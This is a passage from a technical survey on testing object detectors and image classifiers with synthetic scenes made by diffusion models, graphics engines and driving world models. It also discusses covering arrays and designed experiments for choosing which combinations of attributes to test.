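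Occlusion also makes the true box ambiguous. Some detectors draw a box around only the visible part of a car, while others estimate the extent of the whole car. Suppose a car is 100 pixels wide and another car hides 60 of them. A perfect box around the visible part has an IoU of only 0.4 with the box around the whole car, so it would count as a miss at the usual threshold of 0.5. BEV2EGO has the outlines of both the whole car and its visible part. Boreiko and his co-authors compare each predicted box with both and use the higher IoU, so neither type of detector is at a disadvantage.

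For each car, the evaluation takes the most confident "car" box that overlaps enough with it. If two cars have nearly the same box, one prediction for the front car could count for both, and the detector would get credit for a car it missed. The minimum offset between the cars makes this less likely but probably doesn't rule it out, especially when the second car is directly behind the first.

### Generating a road under the cars

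Once the cars are in place, an outpainting model adds the street. SCROD's model gave no control over the road, so BEV2EGO also uses a road mask, an image that marks which pixels should be road.

The mask is computed from the same plan and camera matrix as the positions of the cars. Straight edges on the plan stay straight in the image, so it is enough to cut off any part of a road behind the camera, project the remaining corners, and fill the area between them. The mask narrows towards the horizon at the rate set by the camera position. With a focal length of 500 pixels, for example, a road 100 units wide spans 500 pixels at a distance of 100 units and about 167 pixels at 300.

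BEV2EGO combines two models that SCROD used separately or in other steps. The inpainting version of Stable Diffusion receives the picture with the cars, a mask of the area to fill in, and the prompt. ControlNet, the add-on that made SCROD's cars follow an edge map, here receives the road mask instead and passes its corrections to the inpainting model at every generation step. The inpainting model keeps the cars, ControlNet sets the course of the road, and the prompt determines what the surroundings look like. Boreiko and his co-authors chose an outpainting model after comparing several on image quality and control.

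The road-following model was trained on about 5,400 images from BDD100k, roughly a quarter as many as SCROD's outpainting model. The number is probably smaller because each training image must be labeled with a road mask.

The training images also affect what the model can learn. BDD100k suits the street view because it shows American roads from inside a car. It has few crossroads on beaches, so for such scenes the pipeline depends on what Stable Diffusion had already learned from other pictures. The model has to combine a road layout from one source with scenery from another, and the resulting images may be less reliable than those of ordinary city streets.

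The prompts can be short because the other inputs already determine much of the image. One prompt describes cars driving near a lake and adds a few words about high image quality. It doesn't name the cars' colours or types, since their pictures are already in the scene. This avoids the attribute-binding problem and lets the tester change the background without rewriting the description of the cars.

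The mask doesn't specify lane markings, kerbs, traffic lights or the direction of the sunlight, so the model fills these in differently for each seed. The mask also has the same basic shape for all six backgrounds. Even with the highway prompt, it includes a level crossroads, which real highways usually don't have. The model can follow the mask and produce an unusual highway, or follow the prompt and depart from the mask, which may leave a car beside the road.

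## What can graphics engines and newer driving-scene generators control?

Unlike the outpainting model in BEV2EGO, a graphics engine calculates every pixel from 3D models of the road and cars, so a car the tester puts on the road stays there. Besides graphics engines, Boreiko and colleagues rejected neural radiance fields, which reconstruct a 3D scene from photographs, because these scale poorly to many different objects and types of scene.

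Newer generators take a 3D layout of a street and draw all of it, including the cars. They can produce moving scenes and views from several cameras at once, which BEV2EGO cannot do. However, the tester can no longer be sure that each car appears at its labeled position.

### Rendering scenes from 3D models

*3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) presents an open-source test tool that uses the 3D graphics program Blender. The user collects 3D models of objects and surroundings, then lists the properties to vary, such as angle, position, zoom, background, surface texture and lighting. 3DB renders combinations of these and records the tested model's response to each picture. It also supplies the exact outline of each object, the distance to each pixel, and a map linking each pixel to a point on the object's surface.

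With this map, a tester can check whether the result depends on which part of an object is visible. Leclerc and his co-authors tested a ResNet-18, a common image classifier, and found that it recognised a coffee mug less often when the inside was visible. They suspected that its recognition relied on coffee being in the mug, so they wrote a control that fills the mug with any mixture of water, milk and coffee. The classifier made the same prediction for all the liquids in only 20.7 per cent of the views. They also found an error that depends on a combination of attributes. The classifier was generally good at recognising an orange at double zoom, but failed at that zoom in one well-lit mountain scene.

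3DB also works with object detectors, but the published experiments mainly test this classifier. When the team recreated rendered scenes with real objects, the classifier's success or failure matched the simulation in 85 per cent of cases.

A rendered object can still be much harder or easier to recognise than a real one. In a simple pose on a white background, the classifier recognised the rendered bowl only 17.5 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for photographs of bowls in its usual test set. For baseballs, it scored 100 per cent on renderings and 66 per cent on photographs. Because each class had only one 3D model, it is hard to tell whether the bowl looked artificial or was just unusual. Making the models realistic also takes manual work, since the scans did not capture how metal reflects light and the team had to adjust the objects' surfaces by hand.

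*PUG* (2023), a project by Meta's research laboratory FAIR and its partners, uses 3D models and the Unreal Engine, a popular video-game engine. The team bought some of the models from the engine's online store. One of the project's data sets combines 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, three sizes, four textures and four camera orientations. The team rendered every combination, for a total of 215,040 images. Each 512-by-512-pixel image took about a second on an older data-centre processor, so 64 processors finished the set in about an hour. SCROD's full chain takes roughly 50 times as long per image.

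Exactly the same elephant appears in front of all 64 backgrounds, so if a classifier recognises it on a road but not in a museum, the background must be the cause. SCROD and BEV2EGO can't separate the effects of object and background as well, because outpainting may slightly change the car. But a renderer has no seed that varies the unspecified details. To find out whether a failure is a coincidence, the tester has to vary something else, such as the lighting, or use several 3D models of the same kind of object.

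Driving simulators add control over traffic. CARLA, an open simulator that also uses the Unreal Engine, lets the tester control the weather, the map and every vehicle and pedestrian. *PUG* describes such simulators as especially useful for training and evaluating models on rare events. The tester knows the true bounding box of every object in every frame, but can only choose from cars and streets that somebody has already built. Adding another type of car takes a complete 3D model with realistic surfaces, whereas SCROD needs one photograph. A detector trained on photographs may also fail in a simulator just because the scene looks like a game.

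### Drawing a street from 3D boxes

The first generators for street scenes lost part of the 3D layout: BEVGen's flat plan has no heights, and BEVControl lost depth by projecting the layout into the camera image. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *MagicDrive*, kept the full 3D box of each object. Their model generates an image from five inputs:

image = G(M, B, L, P, z)

M is a road map seen from above. B is a list of boxes, each with a class, such as "car" or "pedestrian", and the 3D coordinates of its eight corners. L is text describing the scene, such as its weather and time of day. P describes the camera's lens, position and direction, and z is random noise. The team started from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and trained the added parts on 700 scenes from nuScenes, a collection of drives filmed with six cameras.

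BEV2EGO calculates where a car belongs in the image, whereas MagicDrive learns this from examples. MagicDrive takes in the road map through a branch like ControlNet, and the boxes through the same kind of layer as the words of the prompt. To measure control, Gao et al. used a second network to recover the layout from the generated images and compared it with the requested layout. The IoU for vehicles was 27 per cent with separate boxes, but only 5.5 per cent when they drew the vehicles on the road map instead.

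The projection the model learns may not carry over to other cameras. *V2VCrafter* (2026) reports that retraining MagicDrive and its successor on a different driving data set failed completely until the researchers added masks showing the layout from each camera's viewpoint. Calculating the projection, as BEV2EGO does, therefore seems safer for a new camera arrangement.

A tester can use MagicDrive to turn or delete a vehicle, change the road, or switch from day to night. But the box that describes each vehicle gives only its class, position and size, so a tester cannot ask for one brown sports car among other cars. Gao and his co-authors also found that generated night scenes were brighter than real ones, and that the model could not generate weather missing from nuScenes. The controls can also interfere with each other. Strengthening the road map's influence made the roads more accurate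 but the vehicles slightly less accurate.

The bigger problem for testing is that the labels may be wrong. In BEV2EGO, the picture of the car exists before the street, so the pipeline knows which pixels belong to the car. MagicDrive is given a box for each object but may not draw the object there. Gao and his co-authors generated images from the boxes of real scenes and ran BEVFusion, a 3D object detector trained on real data, on both the real and the generated images. Its mAP was 23.5 on the real images and 12.3 on the generated ones, both at 224 by 400 pixels. MagicDrive may have left out or misplaced some objects, or the detector may have missed correctly placed objects that looked artificial. The two scores don't show how much each cause contributed.

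For example, suppose a tester requests a car 100 pixels wide, and the generator draws it 40 pixels too far to the right. A detector that puts a perfect box around the drawn car gets an IoU of only 0.43 with the requested box, so the test counts a miss at the usual threshold of 0.5. If the generator regularly misplaces distant cars this way, the miss will recur over many seeds and look like a systematic error of the detector.

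Gao and his co-authors used the detector to judge their generator, not to look for the detector's weaknesses. They also used generated images as extra training data, which raised the mAP of a camera-only BEVFusion from 32.9 to 35.4 on real images. This gain is useful, but it is little evidence that the labels are good enough for testing, because a detector can learn from data with some wrong boxes even though a few of them can ruin a test of one rare subgroup.

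### From single images to video

*MagicDrive-V2* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to videos of up to 241 frames from six cameras, with 848 by 1600 pixels per camera. The tester sets the motion of each vehicle by giving its box in every frame. This was difficult to implement because the new generator compresses time, representing about four frames as one step. When the team reduced the boxes for the whole video to a single summary, vehicles left trails behind them. The team solved this by compressing the boxes at the same rate as the frames.

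On the first 16 frames of each video, a detector's mAP rose from 11.9 with MagicDrive to 18.2 with MagicDrive-V2. These scores come from a different detector than the 12.3 above, so they are not comparable with it. MagicDrive-V2 also used a language model to write richer descriptions of the training videos, including road types and buildings, which gives testers more control over the background.

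Later papers still report problems with accuracy. *InstaDrive* (2026) reports that MagicDrive-V2 has difficulty placing vehicles precisely and keeping each vehicle consistent over time. *GenieDrive* (2025) reports that the generator matches the requested layout more closely when it follows a 3D grid that marks which parts of space are occupied. Both papers promote competing models, but the criticism is plausible because MagicDrive's images were far from matching real ones in the detector test.

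### Keeping several cameras consistent

Some detectors combine images from cameras all around the vehicle. If a generator drew each image separately, a lorry that crosses from one camera's view into the next might be red in the first and white in the second. A detector could then fail because of an inconsistency that would not occur in a real scene.

MagicDrive handles this with cross-view attention, which lets each image use information from its left and right neighbours while the model generates them:

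h_out = h_in + A(left) + A(right)

A(i) = softmax(Q K_iᵀ / √d) V_i

Here h_in is the network's current description of one image. Q comes from that image, K_i and V_i come from the neighbour i, and d is the length of the vectors. The product of Q and K_i scores how relevant each part of the neighbouring image is. The softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, which the model uses to average V_i. Several such layers in a row can pass information between cameras that are not neighbours.

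Removing this kind of attention from GenieDrive made the same vehicle look different in different cameras. But attention only encourages consistency and doesn't guarantee it. *AnyScene* (2026) argues that limited exchange between views makes it hard to enforce exact geometry. For example, a lorry may have the right colour in both images while its edges don't line up between them.

*MagicDrive3D* (2024) first generates a video as seen from several cameras, then turns it into a single 3D scene made of many small, soft-edged blobs, a technique called Gaussian splatting. The tester can render this scene from any viewpoint, and all the views show the same objects. However, the scene is mostly static, and any car that the video generator misplaced stays misplaced. A tester doesn't need the 3D reconstruction for a detector that looks at one image at a time.

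### Turning a drawn layout into realistic video

Conventional graphics can also set the geometry while a generator adds the realistic look. NVIDIA has developed this approach in its Cosmos models. *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (2025) describes an early driving version that turned a detailed road map and a prompt into video from one camera, and a second model added the other cameras. The general model behind the driving version, Cosmos-Transfer1, also accepts videos of object outlines, edges or depth maps. A simulator can supply all of these along with exact bounding boxes, so a tester could get realistic images without building realistic 3D surfaces.

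The boxes are correct for the simulator's scene, but the generator can change that scene. *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025) shows a video in which an older model added a distorted black car behind a silver one, although neither the prompt nor the control video included it. If a detector found the black car, its correct detection would be counted as a false alarm because the car has no box.

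That paper introduces a successor, Cosmos-Transfer2.5, which follows a drawn video for each of seven cameras. The drawings show lane markings, traffic lights and vehicles as 3D boxes. The boxes indicate which way each vehicle faces and which parts are hidden, which leaves less ambiguity when one car is behind another. The projection is calculated, as in BEV2EGO, but the generator still produces the cars in the final video.

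In *Cosmos 3* (2026), at least one of the model's two versions matched or beat Cosmos-Transfer2.5 on each driving measure, but neither version did so on all of them. Trained annotators rated from 1 to 3 how well the generated videos followed the layout, and a video could get the top rating if lanes, crossings and objects were mostly in the right places. That standard is reasonable for judging the general quality of a scene but too loose for a detector test in which one car's box decides the result.

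NVIDIA's *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* (2026) adds two newer driving models, with public code and weights. Both generate video for up to 11 cameras and matching data for a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. The first produces a whole clip of up to about 13 seconds. The second generates 0.4 seconds at a time and can take new instructions between steps, so the scene can react to a driving system.

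The drawn layout sets the road and the vehicles' positions and motion. The text sets time of day, weather, road condition and region, and the training descriptions also include details such as vehicle colours. A tester can therefore ask for a brown car, but only in words, so the attribute-binding problem may return. Each camera has its own description, because a car that moves left in one view may move right in another.

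To keep the sensors consistent, the model can process each sensor's data using information from the others over the previous 0.4 seconds. It represents camera images in steps of 4/30 of a second and lidar scans in steps of 1/10, so their times coincide every 0.4 seconds. Limiting the exchange also reduces computation. For 11 cameras and 100 time steps, the developers estimate that a similar split of attention needs about a tenth of the calculations of unrestricted attention. The model also learns a fixed identity for each camera on NVIDIA's test vehicles, which works well for that arrangement but may not work for a camera in a new place.

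NVIDIA's developers write that such a simulator's usefulness for a particular purpose still needs independent validation. OmniDreams, another NVIDIA model with public code and weights, is intended for closed-loop tests, in which the driving system steers through the generated scene.

### World models from Wayve and Waymo

A driving world model generates how a scene continues, usually in response to the vehicle's own actions. An early one, *GAIA-1* (Hu, Russell and colleagues, 2023), from the British company Wayve, is controlled with video, text and driving actions. The model in Wayve's *GAIA 2 Technical Report* (2025) also lets the tester set the location, direction and size of other road users, the weather, the time of day, the country, the number and type of lanes, crossings and traffic lights. It generates views from cameras all around the vehicle.

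Wayve followed GAIA-2 with GAIA-3 in December 2025. James (2025) reports in a trade magazine that GAIA-3 has 15 billion parameters, about twice as many as its predecessor, and that Wayve built it to evaluate complete driving systems. According to the trade site EVMagz, it can generate dangerous "what-if" versions of a situation and change the visual conditions. These reports repeat the company's claims and don't include measurements of how closely the cars match their requested positions.

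The robotaxi company Waymo (2026) adapted Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind, to generate camera and lidar data. Engineers can control the generated scenes by changing the vehicle's driving actions, the layout of roads and traffic, or a text description. They can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would record. Because Genie 3 was trained on a very large and varied set of videos, the adapted model can generate scenes that Waymo's vehicles have never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road.

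Waymo uses the model to test its whole driving system, so it may be enough that the vehicle avoids the elephant. Testing a detector on its own also requires knowing where the elephant is in every frame. If the tester asked for the elephant only in words, there is no box to compare the detector's output with, so a person or another model has to label the video. Neither Waymo's announcement nor the reports on GAIA-3 mention a public release of the weights, so outside researchers can't easily check the results.

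According to the survey *World Models* (2026), it is an open question how much realistic video improves driving decisions, other than by providing more training data.

### Comparing the controls

In the table, "exact" means a program calculates the attribute from a known setting. "Requested" means a generator receives the setting but may not follow it precisely.

| Method | Position and angle | Look of one car | Background | Weather or light | Viewpoint | Motion | Basis of the true box |
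|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3DB and PUG | Exact | Exact, needs a 3D model | Exact, from a collection | Exact lighting | Exact | Still images | 3D model |
| CARLA | Exact | Exact, from available models | Exact, from available maps | Exact | Exact | Exact | 3D model |
| BEV2EGO | Exact position, approximate angle | Photograph and prompt | Road mask and text | Text | Calculated, with approximate views of cars | Still images | Pixels of the inserted car |
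| MagicDrive and MagicDrive-V2 | Requested | Class and size only | Road map and text | Text | Requested | Requested in each frame | Requested box |
| Newest Cosmos driving models | Requested | Text | Drawn map and text | Text | Cameras of a known vehicle | Requested in each frame | Requested box |
| GAIA-2 | Requested | Size | Requested road features and country | Requested | Surrounding cameras | Requested | Requested box |
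| Waymo World Model | Requested | Text | Layout and text | Text | Waymo's sensors | Requested | Requested layout, if there is one |

For the brown sports car in the forest, a graphics engine would be the best choice if 3D models of the car and a realistic forest already existed. Without those models, SCROD or BEV2EGO is more practical. The newer generators are better suited to errors that involve motion, several cameras or a whole traffic situation, as long as the tester checks the position of each car in the generated images.

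The tester should also check whether changing one attribute accidentally changes another. In *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures*, Sarkar (2026) deliberately built a simple image generator with this fault. Choosing a "rough" drawing style also made the objects 30 per cent larger, and a "sketchy" style made them 21 per cent smaller. In a statistical test of what affected a vision model's errors, the score for style rose from 2.4 to 7.1, while the score for size fell from 11.4 to 3.6. A tester who didn't know about the fault would have blamed style for errors that were partly due to size. Sarkar expects diffusion models to separate attributes less well than conventional graphics, but has not yet tested the method on them. In a street scene, for example, a prompt for snow might also make the cars paler, so a detector that seems to fail in snow might actually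 be failing on pale cars.

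## Which combinations of attributes should be tested?

BEV2EGO's attribute lists look short. A tester can choose from five car types, 11 colours, 19 rotation angles, six backgrounds and seven resolutions. For a single car, that already makes

5 × 11 × 19 × 6 × 7 = 43,890

combinations, before the tester decides where to put the car. With nine seeds for each, there are 395,010 images. SCROD's steps take about 50 seconds per image on an A100, so running all of them for every image would occupy one such processor for about 229 days.

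The tester can make the lower-resolution images by shrinking existing ones, which leaves 6,270 combinations to generate and takes about 33 days. If the tester also generates each of the 1,045 cars once and repeats only the outpainting, at 5 seconds per image, the total falls to about 3.8 days. All nine images of a car then share one picture of it, as in SCROD's tests with generated backgrounds.

Varying position adds more combinations than these reductions remove. Boreiko and colleagues place cars in steps of one unit, which gives about 12,000 settings of road and position, and they vary each car's height in five steps. One car then has about 2.7 billion combinations. A second car with its own type, colour and angle would multiply this by up to 1,045 again. Many of these scenes would look almost the same, but even a much coarser grid is too large to run in full, so the tester has to choose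 which combinations to run.

### Drawing scenes at random

The 1,200 scenes that Boreiko and his co-authors drew at random contain 2,400 cars. Even if every car had a different combination of type, colour, angle, background and resolution, they would cover only about 5 per cent of the 43,890 possible combinations.

A sample of this size is more useful for averages. Each of the 55 pairs of colour and car type occurs about 44 times, so the team could compare how often detectors failed on different pairs, such as white sedans and black sports cars. Averaged over ten models, the hardest colour was white for sedans, black for sports cars and orange for SUVs. A tester who tried the colours only on sedans would have wrongly concluded that white was also the hardest colour for sports cars. With about 44 cars per pair, though, part of each difference may come from the angles and occlusions that happened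 to occur with a colour.

Random sampling also lets the tester estimate how much of the domain is affected. If a detector fails on a share q of all scenes, the chance that n random scenes contain none of these failures is

(1 − q)ⁿ

For n = 1,200 and q = 0.25 per cent, this is about 5 per cent. A tester whose detector passed all 1,200 scenes could therefore be fairly confident that it fails on less than 0.25 per cent of the domain. But 0.25 per cent of 43,890 combinations is still about 110. If only one combination causes a failure, the chance that 1,200 random single-car scenes include it is less than 3 per cent.

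### Covering every pair or triple of values

Combinatorial testing is a method from software engineering whose central tool is the covering array. *TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) describes a covering array as a minimal set of tests with t-way coverage, which means that for any t attributes, every combination of their values occurs in at least one test. With t = 2, the tests contain every pair of values from two different attributes. The method assumes that most failures are caused by a combination of only a few attribute values.

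For example, suppose a tester has two car types, two colours and two backgrounds, which make eight combinations. Four tests are enough to cover all the pairs:

| Test | Type | Colour | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sedan | Brown | Forest |
| 2 | Sedan | White | City |
| 3 | SUV | Brown | City |
| 4 | SUV | White | Forest |

In the four tests, each type occurs with each colour and each background, and each colour occurs with each background. If a detector fails on brown cars in forests, whatever their type, it fails test 1. If it fails only on brown sedans in the city, it passes all four tests, because none of them combines these three values.

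In BEV2EGO's grid, the attributes with the most values are angle, with 19, and colour, with 11. They form 209 angle-colour pairs, and a test with one car can contain only one of these, so a plan that covers all pairs needs at least 209 combinations.

A simple construction reaches this minimum. The tester numbers the angles a from 0 to 18 and the colours c from 0 to 10, and tests each of the 209 pairs once. The remainder of a + c after division by 11 determines the resolution, the remainder of a + 2c determines the background, and the remainder of a + 3c determines the car type. Each of the 11 possible remainders is assigned a value. Several remainders share a value, but every value needs at least one. The 209 combinations then include every pair of values from any two lists. With 209 combinations drawn at random, about 77 of the angle and colour pairs would probably be missing.

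Higher coverage requires more combinations. The table gives the smallest possible number, again found by multiplying the lengths of the longest lists. For triples and sets of four, an actual plan may need more.

| Coverage | Fewest combinations | Images with nine seeds | A100 time at 50 seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 209 | 1,881 | 1.1 days |
| All triples | 1,463 | 13,167 | 7.6 days |
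| All sets of four | 8,778 | 79,002 | 46 days |
| Every combination | 43,890 | 395,010 | 229 days |

Testers rarely build such plans by hand. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) lists several programs that build them, including ACTS and PICT. The tester may also have to rule out some combinations. In an example from that study, only 34 of 36 combinations are valid. In a street scene, a tester might exclude cars standing sideways on a highway, but the plan must still cover all the remaining pairs.

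The idea also works for images with several objects. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes LV-CIT, a method for testing classifiers that assign several labels to an image. It assembles images from objects with known labels so that every combination of t label values occurs. A tester with two-car scenes could similarly place each car type next to each of the others.

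### PromptAttack: covering triples with text prompts

Metzen and colleagues used combinatorial testing in PromptAttack, their method for testing image classifiers. Testing a classifier doesn't require bounding boxes, so one text-to-image model can make all the pictures. The tester lists attributes and their values, then writes a prompt template with a gap for each attribute. For minivans, the template was "*viewpoint* view of *size* *colour* minivan in front of *weather* *background*". Some lists include a blank value, which leaves that attribute out of the prompt.

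The researchers first checked whether such prompts produce all the requested subgroups. They combined five colours, five backgrounds and four types of car into 100 subgroups and generated 40,000 images, 400 for each. They generated another 40,000 with the prompt "An image of a car." and used CLIP to sort both sets into the subgroups. If the images were spread evenly, each subgroup would get 1 per cent. With the detailed prompts, every subgroup got at least 0.5 per cent, even at the lower end of the statistical uncertainty. With the plain prompt, the rarest subgroup got less than 0.01 per cent. A tester who doesn't specify the scene will therefore mostly get ordinary cars.

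CLIP assigned about 89 per cent of the images from the detailed prompts to the requested subgroup, but it may have misclassified some correct images and accepted some incorrect ones.

Next, Metzen and his co-authors tested whether the method can find an error that is known to exist. They used CLIP as a classifier that chooses between "car" and "truck" according to which text fits an image better. They then sabotaged it. To plant an error for red vans in forests, for example, they would add a text for a red car, one for a car with a forest background, and one for a van. Only the lowest of the three scores counts:

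s_trap = min(s_red, s_forest, s_van)

The scores for car, truck and trap are then converted into probabilities that add up to 1, and the classifier answers "truck" if

p_truck + p_trap > p_car

Because of the minimum, the trap score is high only if the image fits all three texts. The planted error therefore requires three attributes to occur together.

The researchers planted 20 such errors, each in a separate classifier, and ranked the 100 subgroups by how badly the classifier did on them. With 16 or more images per subgroup, the results were very close to the ideal of ranking the planted subgroup first. For this purpose, following the prompt matters more than how good the image looks. As few as five generation steps worked well, even though the images looked much worse. Stable Diffusion 1.5 did far better than two newer versions, in which the colour of the car leaked into the background.

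This experiment tests the images and the scoring but not the choice of combinations. The researchers ranked all 100 subgroups, so the planted one was always among them.

### What PromptAttack found in ImageNet classifiers

The main experiment used five classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Four viewpoints, four sizes, 13 colours, six kinds of weather and 15 backgrounds make 18,720 subgroups of minivans. Metzen and his co-authors covered all triples of attribute values with 1,230 subgroups, close to the minimum of 1,170. With 16 images per subgroup, they needed 19,680 images instead of almost 300,000. They could use the same images to test all five classifiers and to check for confusion with 11 other vehicle classes.

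The best-known result concerns rear views of small orange minivans in front of a snowy forest. VGG16, an older network, labelled 25 per cent of these images as snowplows, while ConvNeXt-B, a newer one, did so for only 1 per cent. ConvNeXt-B labelled nearly all of the same images as minivans, so most of them probably do show minivans.

For a third network, ViT-B/16, the researchers also changed the attributes one at a time. The network still recognised the minivans after each change, but when they combined all the changes, it labelled 300 of 1,000 images as snowplows. Metzen and his co-authors suggest that snowplows are more often orange and more often photographed in snowy forests than minivans are, and that a rear view hides the fact that the minivan has no plough.

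Covering all triples guaranteed that "orange", "snowy" and "forest" would occur together in some prompt, but not that the prompt would also have this subgroup's viewpoint and size. If the error also depends on the rear view, the researchers were partly lucky to find it.

They also tested the classifiers on 16 real photographs that matched the description. The models labelled six to eight of them as snowplows, so the confusion also occurs with real images. ConvNeXt-B was wrong on six of the photographs, or 38 per cent, although it had made almost no such errors on the generated images. The team selected the photographs with CLIP and then by hand, and 16 are too few to estimate an error rate.

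Coverage also depends on whether the generated images match their prompts. Many of the supposed rear views were partly side views. Prompts for people in the background often produced none, and "lightning" usually produced good lighting instead of lightning. Some triples in the plan may therefore never appear in the images. According to a feature in ICCV Daily (2023), a conference newsletter, checking thousands of images by hand wasn't possible, so Metzen had to adjust the prompts, for example by giving the word "minivan" 1.5 times its normal weight.

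In a second experiment, the researchers looked for a known and offensive error in which a classifier labels people as apes. They tested 1,371 of 12,150 combinations of age, gender, region, hair and background on two networks. One network mislabelled up to 25 per cent of the images in some subgroups. It did worst on old African men with long hair, and the other network did worst mainly on young Arab women. The test allowed only two answers, human or ape, so the networks might often have chosen another label in normal use. The generated people also looked quite similar, so the error may apply to a narrower group than the prompt describes.

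### Estimating the effect of each attribute

A covering array shows which tests failed, while a designed experiment is meant to estimate how much each attribute contributes to the failures. In 2026, Sarkar proposed applying designed experiments, an old statistical method, to vision models, using a controllable image generator to produce the test images.

The main effect of an attribute is the average change in the result when that attribute changes. An interaction is how much the effect of one attribute depends on another. Suppose a detector misses 45 per cent of brown cars in forests, but only 5 per cent of brown cars in the city and 5 per cent of white cars in either place. On average, it misses 25 per cent of brown cars and 5 per cent of white ones, so the main effect of colour is 20 percentage points. The main effect of background is also 20 points. But colour makes a difference of 40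 points in the forest and none in the city. The interaction is half the difference between these two effects, or 20 points. A tester who computed only main effects would conclude that brown paint and forests each cause misses, although the miss rate rises only when the two occur together.

A detector can have serious weaknesses even when all main effects are zero. If it misses 45 per cent of brown cars in forests and of white cars in the city, but only 5 per cent of brown cars in the city and of white cars in forests, its average miss rate is 25 per cent for each colour and each background.

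Sarkar's method sorts the images by the value of one attribute at a time and computes

F = variation in loss between the groups ÷ variation in loss within the groups

The loss measures how wrong the model is on an image. A high F means the errors depend on the attribute. Sarkar distinguishes two causes. The model may do badly on attribute values that were rare or absent in training, or it may rely on something irrelevant to the task, such as the background. This calculation covers only main effects, and Sarkar acknowledges that interactions may require a larger design and a different analysis.

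To save images, the method uses a fractional factorial design, a balanced selection from all the combinations. Five attributes with two values each have 32 combinations, and Sarkar's plan uses eight. The two values of each attribute are shown as + and −:

| Run | A | B | C | D = A × B | E = A × C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | − | − | − | + | + |
| 2 | + | − | − | − | − |
| 3 | − | + | − | − | + |
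| 4 | + | + | − | + | − |
| 5 | − | − | + | + | − |
| 6 | + | − | + | − | + |
| 7 | − | + | + | − | − |
| 8 | + | + | + | + | + |

Every pair of values occurs exactly twice, so this is also a covering array for pairs. But D is + exactly when A and B have the same sign. If A is colour, B is background and D is size, a tester can't distinguish an effect of size from an interaction between colour and background. The plan in the supplement is not Resolution IV, a grade that would rule out this confusion, although Sarkar gives it that grade and writes that it keeps main effects separate. A Resolution IV design for five attributes needs 16 runs.

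The published experiments did not use the eight-run plan, so they provide little evidence of how well such a small plan works. Sarkar computed F from 5,000 balanced images in the first experiment and 400 in the second.

In the first experiment, a network learned to recognise squares, ellipses and hearts. In its training images, each shape appeared only in its own strip of the picture and in only five of 40 orientations. The analysis identified both faults, with an F of 45.9 for orientation and 2.1 for horizontal position. It also gave a significant result for size, where Sarkar had planted no fault. The F for size was 5.8, higher than for horizontal position, so a higher F does not necessarily indicate a planted fault.

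The analysis explained why the network failed, but using it to choose training images worked less well than choosing them at random. Training on 3,000 images chosen to correct the two faults raised accuracy from 49.9 to at most 79.0 per cent, while training on the same number of random images from the full balanced set raised it to 82.4 per cent.

The second experiment used a network that labels each pixel of a simple scene and had been trained only on plain backgrounds without occlusion. Background complexity had by far the highest F, 89.8, while occlusion had 5.9. Additional training raised the mean IoU from 0.948 to at least 0.998, but training on random scenes raised it to 1.000, so this task was probably too easy to compare the methods.

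Metzen and his co-authors had already used a related analysis, functional ANOVA, which divides the variation in a model's scores among single attributes and interactions between two or more. For minivans mistaken for police vans, colour and background together explained a large part of the variation. For minivans mistaken for snowplows, they needed at least three attributes to explain most of the variation. Sarkar's one-attribute calculation could have shown that snow or orange paint matters, but not that the error depends on their combination.

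### Errors that need more attributes than the plan covers

Suppose a detector fails only at one angle, in one colour and at one resolution. BEV2EGO's grid has 1,463 such triples, and a plan with 209 combinations covers at most 14 per cent of them. If the failure also requires a certain background and car type, the plan has about a 0.5 per cent chance of including it. The brown sports car from the first SCROD example might be such a case, since nobody has published which of its attributes are necessary for the failure.

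The value of testing combinations depends on how many attributes must occur together to cause real failures. The best direct measurement comes from models that answer questions about images. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) combined five kinds of image damage, such as blur, with five kinds of damage to the question's text, such as typing errors. Each kind had four strengths, which gave 400 combinations per question. Of the questions that two Qwen models answered correctly in all 40 tests with only one kind of damage, the models answered 26 to 29 per cent incorrectly under at least one combination.

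Wan and Wang ran all 400 conditions, so they could calculate what smaller plans would have found. Each plan below uses 25 conditions per question, the minimum for covering every pair here, because there are 5 × 5 pairs of damage types.

| How the 25 conditions are chosen | Vulnerable questions found (two Qwen models) |
|---|---|
| At random | 43–44% |
| Covering all pairs | 53–57% |
| Strongest damage first | 65–68% |
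| In an order learned from three other models | About 80% |

Plans that covered every pair of attribute values did better than random selection, but even the best of 64 such plans found less than starting with the strongest damage. Detector testers can apply that rule to occlusion, size and resolution, which have a harder end, but not to colour or angle, which have no strongest value. An order learned from other detectors would work only if the detectors share weaknesses, but Boreiko and colleagues found several errors in 2023 that were much more frequent in one detector than in others.

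Arif and her co-authors instead try to predict how a model will perform on untested combinations. They test it on images with zero, one or two changes, then train a second model on the results to predict the first model's accuracy with three or more. If the changes act independently, the predicted accuracy is the product of the accuracies under each change. A model that is right 90, 80 and 70 per cent of the time under three separate changes should be right about 50 per cent of the time under all three (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7). The second model can also learn where pairs of changes depart from this rule.

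Arif and colleagues included object detection among their five tasks, using YOLOv11 on 1,000 driving images. Three kinds of change at six levels each, including no change, give 216 combinations. They ran 91 of these and predicted the other 125. Across the five tasks, they report an error below 7 per cent for averages over groups of combinations, with 60 to 80 per cent fewer model runs. Such averages are useful for planning, but they can hide a single bad combination. If a detector passes every test with one or two changes and fails only when all three occur together, the second model would have no results from which to predict that failure.

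After finding a failure, the tester still has to work out which attributes cause it. One way is to change one attribute at a time, trying every other value on its list. In BEV2EGO's grid this takes 4 + 10 + 18 + 5 + 6 = 43 more combinations, or about five hours on an A100 with nine seeds. A failure can be limited to a very narrow range of values. In the 2023 SCROD tests, the detector FCOS labelled a purple coupe as a suitcase in all 16 images at −80 degrees and as a car in all 16 at −70. A grid with steps of 20 degrees could have skipped −80, even if it covered every combination of its own values.

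## Can the generator be steered towards failures?

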